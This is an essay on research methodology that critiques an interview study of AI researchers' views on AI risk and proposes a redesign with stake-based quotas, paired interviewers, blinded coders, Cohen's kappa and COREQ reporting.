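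Some participants went further and named a date or a milestone. One company scientist assumed that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate would keep doubling every four months, and thought it might take five more doublings to reach 40 hours. That puts the milestone around spring 2027, when the forecast can be checked regardless of what the scientist's employer gains from it.

The study is evidence of which way companies and universities differ, but not of how much. Participants from both described the difference, so Claude probably didn't invent it. Measuring it would take a new study with larger groups and with coders who don't know who works where. That study would also need new interviews, because opinion inside the companies may have changed since 2025. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an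 open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown.

### Choosing people for a new study

The researchers would first decide whom they want to describe, such as everyone who has built, tested or published research on large AI models in the past three years. They would then divide these people by what they stand to gain or lose, and interview the same number from each group.

| Group | Main stake | Where to find names | Interviews |
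|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who build models | Salary and shares | Technical reports and papers | 8 |
| Company safety staff | Salary, shares and their team's budget | The same | 8 |
| Safety researchers outside companies | Grants from donors worried about AI | Lists of grants and staff | 8 |
| Academics without company or safety money | Standing among colleagues | Conference papers | 8 |
| Founders of and investors in smaller AI firms | Their firms' value | Company registers | 8 |

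The quotas are based on people's stakes rather than their opinions, and researchers can look up a person's employer and funding before inviting them. Within each group, they would invite people in random order until eight agreed. At the 14% rate Field and colleagues achieved, 40 interviews would take about 290 invitations. Company staff who need permission to speak would probably require more invitations per interview.

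No list will be complete. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 names more than 200 people, but many companies now publish fewer names. The researchers should therefore publish the known gaps in the lists. They could also interview a few people who aren't on any list, as long as they leave those people out of the counts.

They would also publish how many people in each group refused, dropped out or never replied, with any reasons given. Few interviewers do this. *Critical Appraisal of Qualitative Studies of Muslim Females’ Perceptions* found that only 15% of 56 studies of physical activity reported refusals or withdrawals with reasons. Refusals matter most when they differ between groups. If eight of ten academics agreed to be interviewed but only eight of 100 company staff did, readers could trust the academics' answers to represent their group more than the staff's answers represent theirs.

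Two interviewers with opposed public views would each conduct half of the interviews in every group. One might campaign for a halt to AI development, as Krueger does, and the other might run an AI company. Both names would appear on every invitation, and a random draw would assign the interviewer only after the person had agreed to take part. If people knew their interviewer before agreeing, sceptics might refuse the campaigner and worried people might refuse the executive, so any difference between the two sets of answers would partly reflect who had agreed to speak to each interviewer. The two interviewers would agree on the questions beforehand, and everyone involved, including coders and co-authors, would publish a statement of interests.

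### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Coding means sorting what people said into categories, such as "names this among the gravest risks". In the new study, someone would first remove names and telltale phrases, such as "our next model", from every transcript. Two other people would then code each transcript separately, without being told where the participant worked or who the interviewer was. After coding, each would guess the participant's employer. If the guesses were usually right, the removal would have failed, and the paper should include that finding.

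Coders can agree by luck, especially when most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates Pₑ by multiplying, for each category, the shares of transcripts that the two coders put in it, then adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

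Suppose two coders had reread the 25 transcripts and each found 20 people who named the risk as one of the most serious, but disagreed slightly about which 20.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 18 | 2 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 3 |

The two coders agree on 21 of 25 transcripts, so Pₒ is 0.84. Since both said yes 80% of the time, Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. If each coder had said yes half the time, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on tumour images, notes that the interpretation of kappa depends on how common a category is and that researchers generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. The coders here would fall short of that despite agreeing on 84% of the transcripts, so a paper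 should include the whole table along with the kappa.

In this example, between 18 and 22 of the participants (72% to 88%) held the view. That range is much narrower than the 11% to 97% for everyone invited. Coding matters more when comparing groups, because one disputed transcript among nine academics changes their share by 11 percentage points.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right. Two people trained in the same safety programme might agree perfectly and make the same mistake, so the coders, like the interviewers, should start from different views.

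Some qualitative researchers reject agreement between coders as a way to judge interview research. Cena et al. (2024) argue in *Quality criteria* that meaning depends on context, so there is no single correct reading for coders to converge on. The objection is reasonable when a researcher is interpreting how scientists talk about their own importance. It is much less convincing when a paper reports that 20 of 25 people hold an opinion, because a count is only useful if another careful reader would arrive at roughly the same number.

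Language models could help as extra coders. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies that had used them. Agreement with human coders ranged from 36% to 99%, depending on factors such as task difficulty and the quality of the instructions, so a model's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. People verified the output in 97% of the studies. In the new study, two models from different companies could each code the transcripts with the employer's name removed, and the human coders could reread any transcript that a model coded differently. Its paper would report the exact models, settings and prompts. Field and colleagues published an example prompt but not the version of Claude they used.

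### Comparison with the COREQ checklist

COREQ is a checklist of 32 items that researchers should report about interviews and focus groups. Tong, Sainsbury and Craig compiled it from 22 earlier checklists in *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (2007). They designed it for health research, but researchers in other fields have used it too. The table below applies some of its items to both studies.

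| COREQ item | Field and colleagues | Proposed study |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's assumptions and interests | Not stated | Stated for interviewers, coders and all authors |
| What participants knew about the interviewer | Field named himself and Krueger at the start | Names and public positions in the invitation |
| How researchers selected participants | Three routes, with the number from each | Random order within quotas |
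| Refusals and reasons | Number given, reasons not | Both, for each group |
| Interview questions | Published | Published before the first interview |
| Number of coders | One, plus Claude for some categories | Two, unaware of employers |
| Consistency between data and findings | Abstract and body differ | An outsider recalculates every figure |

Field and colleagues do well on several items, particularly the interview questions and the consent script, which they print almost in full. But the item on interests refers to the interviewer. Krueger supervised the work and, according to the script, Field conducted the interviews, so the team could have met this item as worded without mentioning Evitable.

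COREQ also leaves out agreement between coders. Some of the 22 checklists that Tong and colleagues started from included it, but COREQ covers only the number of coders. The only item relevant to language models is the one on what software was used to manage the data. Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, call this inadequate and set out a plan to extend COREQ.

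Some critics also think COREQ is poorly suited to certain kinds of interview research. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes* dropped 19 of its items and added four. Tong and colleagues conceded that they had no evidence yet that COREQ would improve reporting, though similar checklists had done so for clinical trials. Reporting all 32 items also can't correct a biased sample, such as one made up of the researchers' friends.

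### What the design would cost

The most serious drawback is reduced anonymity. Suppose 60 people work on safety at one company, and a paper reveals whether a participant is senior, which of five previous employers they came from and which of four periods they joined in. Those details make 40 combinations, with an average of 1.5 people in each, so colleagues could often work out who had spoken. Few staff would then admit anything the company disliked.

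Participant numbers add to the danger, because readers can collect everything that Participant 1 said and build a profile of that person. Field and colleagues put a number beside most quotations, as COREQ recommends, so that readers can see whether a finding depends on two talkative people. The new study could instead label each quotation only with the speaker's group, and state separately how many different people each set of quotations came from. It would publish shareholdings and refusals only as group totals, and would leave out any total that involved only one or two people.

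Equal quotas give small groups too much weight in the overall result. Suppose a study interviews eight people from each of five groups, and safety researchers outside companies make up 5% of the population. Seven of those eight researchers name automated research among the gravest risks, as do two of eight in each of the other groups. Adding up the interviews gives 15 of 40, or 38%, but weighting each group by its real size gives 28%. The paper should therefore report each group separately and give no overall percentage. Each group's result would still be rough, since six out of eight is compatible with anything from about 35% to 97% of a large group.

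A paper can also give arguments too much or too little space. Only two of the 25 people Field interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Giving them half the paper would make a rare opinion look common among such researchers, but giving them a single sentence might leave out the best objection. The researchers running the next study could explain each argument at the length it needs and put beside it the number of people in each group who made it.

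The design would also take longer. If coding a transcript takes two hours, two coders would need 160 hours for 40 interviews, not counting the time to discuss disagreements. A delay of months matters because the participants' opinions, and the systems they describe, may change before the paper appears. The researchers could publish the reasons and quotations once participants had checked them, and add the counts when the coders had finished.
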